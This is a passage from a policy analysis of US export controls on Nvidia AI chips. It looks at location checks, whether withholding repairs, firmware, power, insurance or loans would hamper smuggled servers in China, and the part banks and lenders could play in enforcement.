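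Foster had earlier proposed a stronger measure, telling Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. That would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas a location check only shows that it has been moved. It would also be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia fears.

Beijing has raised similar concerns. China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about possible back doors that would give the United States access, and Nvidia denied having any, according to The Decoder. In July 2026 Beijing criticised the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Such distrust could reduce Nvidia's lawful sales even if the software does only what Nvidia claims, because a Chinese company that can legally buy an H200 may not want the chip's location in an American database.

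*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design that would partly address this concern. The chip would time the signal to a landmark without revealing its identity, and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would protect the owner's privacy, but BIS would have to trust the chip's calculation, which requires much stronger protection against tampering.

### What an AI server needs after its sale

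The withdrawal of a service can only hurt a smuggler who needs it and cannot get it elsewhere. Most of the services a server needs fail this test:

| Service | Usual supplier | Can a smuggled server in China do without that supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and spare parts | Nvidia, server makers and their partners | Mostly, through independent workshops and parts from other servers |
| Firmware and other software | Nvidia and server makers | Yes, for years on an old version, and copies of new ones are easy to pass on |
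| Space and power | Chinese data centres and power companies | No, but Western governments do not control them |
| Insurance | Ordinary property insurers | Yes |
| Loans | Banks and investment funds | Yes, if the buyer pays in advance |

The Reuters news agency reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were already repairing Nvidia's banned AI chips unofficially. One in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 a month and had a room with 256 servers for testing them. A repair usually cost between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), a small fraction of the price of a new chip. Nvidia said that using restricted products without its support made no technical or economic sense, but the demand for repairs suggests that some customers found it worthwhile.

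Chips may also fail too rarely for a ban on spare parts to matter much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 smuggled chips who could not replace any would still have about 9,780 working after five years. If smuggled chips failed ten times as often, about 7,900 would be left.

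The Shenzhen workshop's figures suggest that chips in China need more repairs than this. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies about 3,000 replacements a year, but that workshop alone could repair 6,000. This may be partly because it also repaired older chips that Chinese companies had bought legally before the controls. The American study also counted replacements, not repairs, in a carefully run centre. Even so, a shortage of repairs would reduce China's stock of chips slowly.

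Withholding software would be even less effective. Anyone can download the drivers that let a computer use Nvidia's data-centre chips, without proving they own one. If Nvidia restricted the downloads, a single customer in Malaysia could pass on a copy that would work on every smuggled chip of that model. Nvidia could prevent this by making the software check each chip over the internet, but lawful customers who work offline would then need an exception. An owner can also keep using the version that came with the server. New AI programs may eventually need a newer driver, but by then the chip may be nearly obsolete.

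AI servers need too much power and cooling to run in an ordinary office. This is no obstacle in China, which has large data centres and controls its power supply. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that companies planned to put more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, though it found no proof that they had the chips. Space and power are more useful for checking whether a buyer in Malaysia can run the servers it orders.

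Ports require proof of insurance from tankers, but no one requires it before a server can run. An owner in Shenzhen can insure a server against fire with a Chinese company or go without insurance. Western insurers may cover a server on its way to Malaysia, but they have no leverage over its owner once it reaches China.

A service ban is much more likely to work against the factories that make Chinese chips. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance and parts from its manufacturer, and very few companies can supply them. The MATCH Act, one of the other two bills attached to the defence bill, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. According to Faisal, negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies such as ASML would instead need American permission. Allied countries would have 150 days to align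 their rules. These restrictions would not stop the smuggling of Nvidia servers, but they could limit how many Chinese chips replace them.

### Banks and lenders

American export rules already forbid anyone to finance, store, transport "or otherwise service" a controlled item if they know it was exported illegally. In principle this covers a repair shop in Shenzhen as well as a bank in New York. The bank could face heavy penalties, but the repair shop has little to fear from American law unless it needs American customers, suppliers or dollars.

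In November 2023 BIS and the US Treasury's financial intelligence bureau, FinCEN, asked banks to mark reports of suspected export-control evasion with a special code so that investigators could find them. In October 2024 BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists, review past payments for warning signs, and resolve any they found before handling further transactions for the customer involved. BIS asked for checks before payment only in narrower cases, such as a cross-border payment that probably relates to an export and involves certain listed parties.

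BIS guidance from May 2025 is specific to AI chips and written mainly for exporters. Its warning signs include a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space, and payment from a company with no apparent connection to the stated use. A bank can look for such payments, but it rarely knows how much electricity a customer's building receives.

In the alleged Tampa scheme, Janford Realtor's bank had good reason to ask questions if it saw a property company receiving money from China and paying an electronics dealer. The dealer's bank would have seen only an American company paying for electronics. A data-centre operator with real customers is harder for banks to catch than this kind of front company, because its payments for thousands of servers look normal.

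Lenders have a stronger reason than banks that merely transfer money to find out where chips are. In 2023 the American cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. If a borrower secretly sent such chips to China, the lender would lose its collateral. A lender could therefore require every chip to report its location and demand repayment if some stopped reporting. Its commercial interest would then support the export rules, which is rare in the chip trade. The pause in lending to new Malaysian data centres in November suggests that lenders there respond to legal risk. But smugglers can avoid lenders when their Chinese customers pay in advance.
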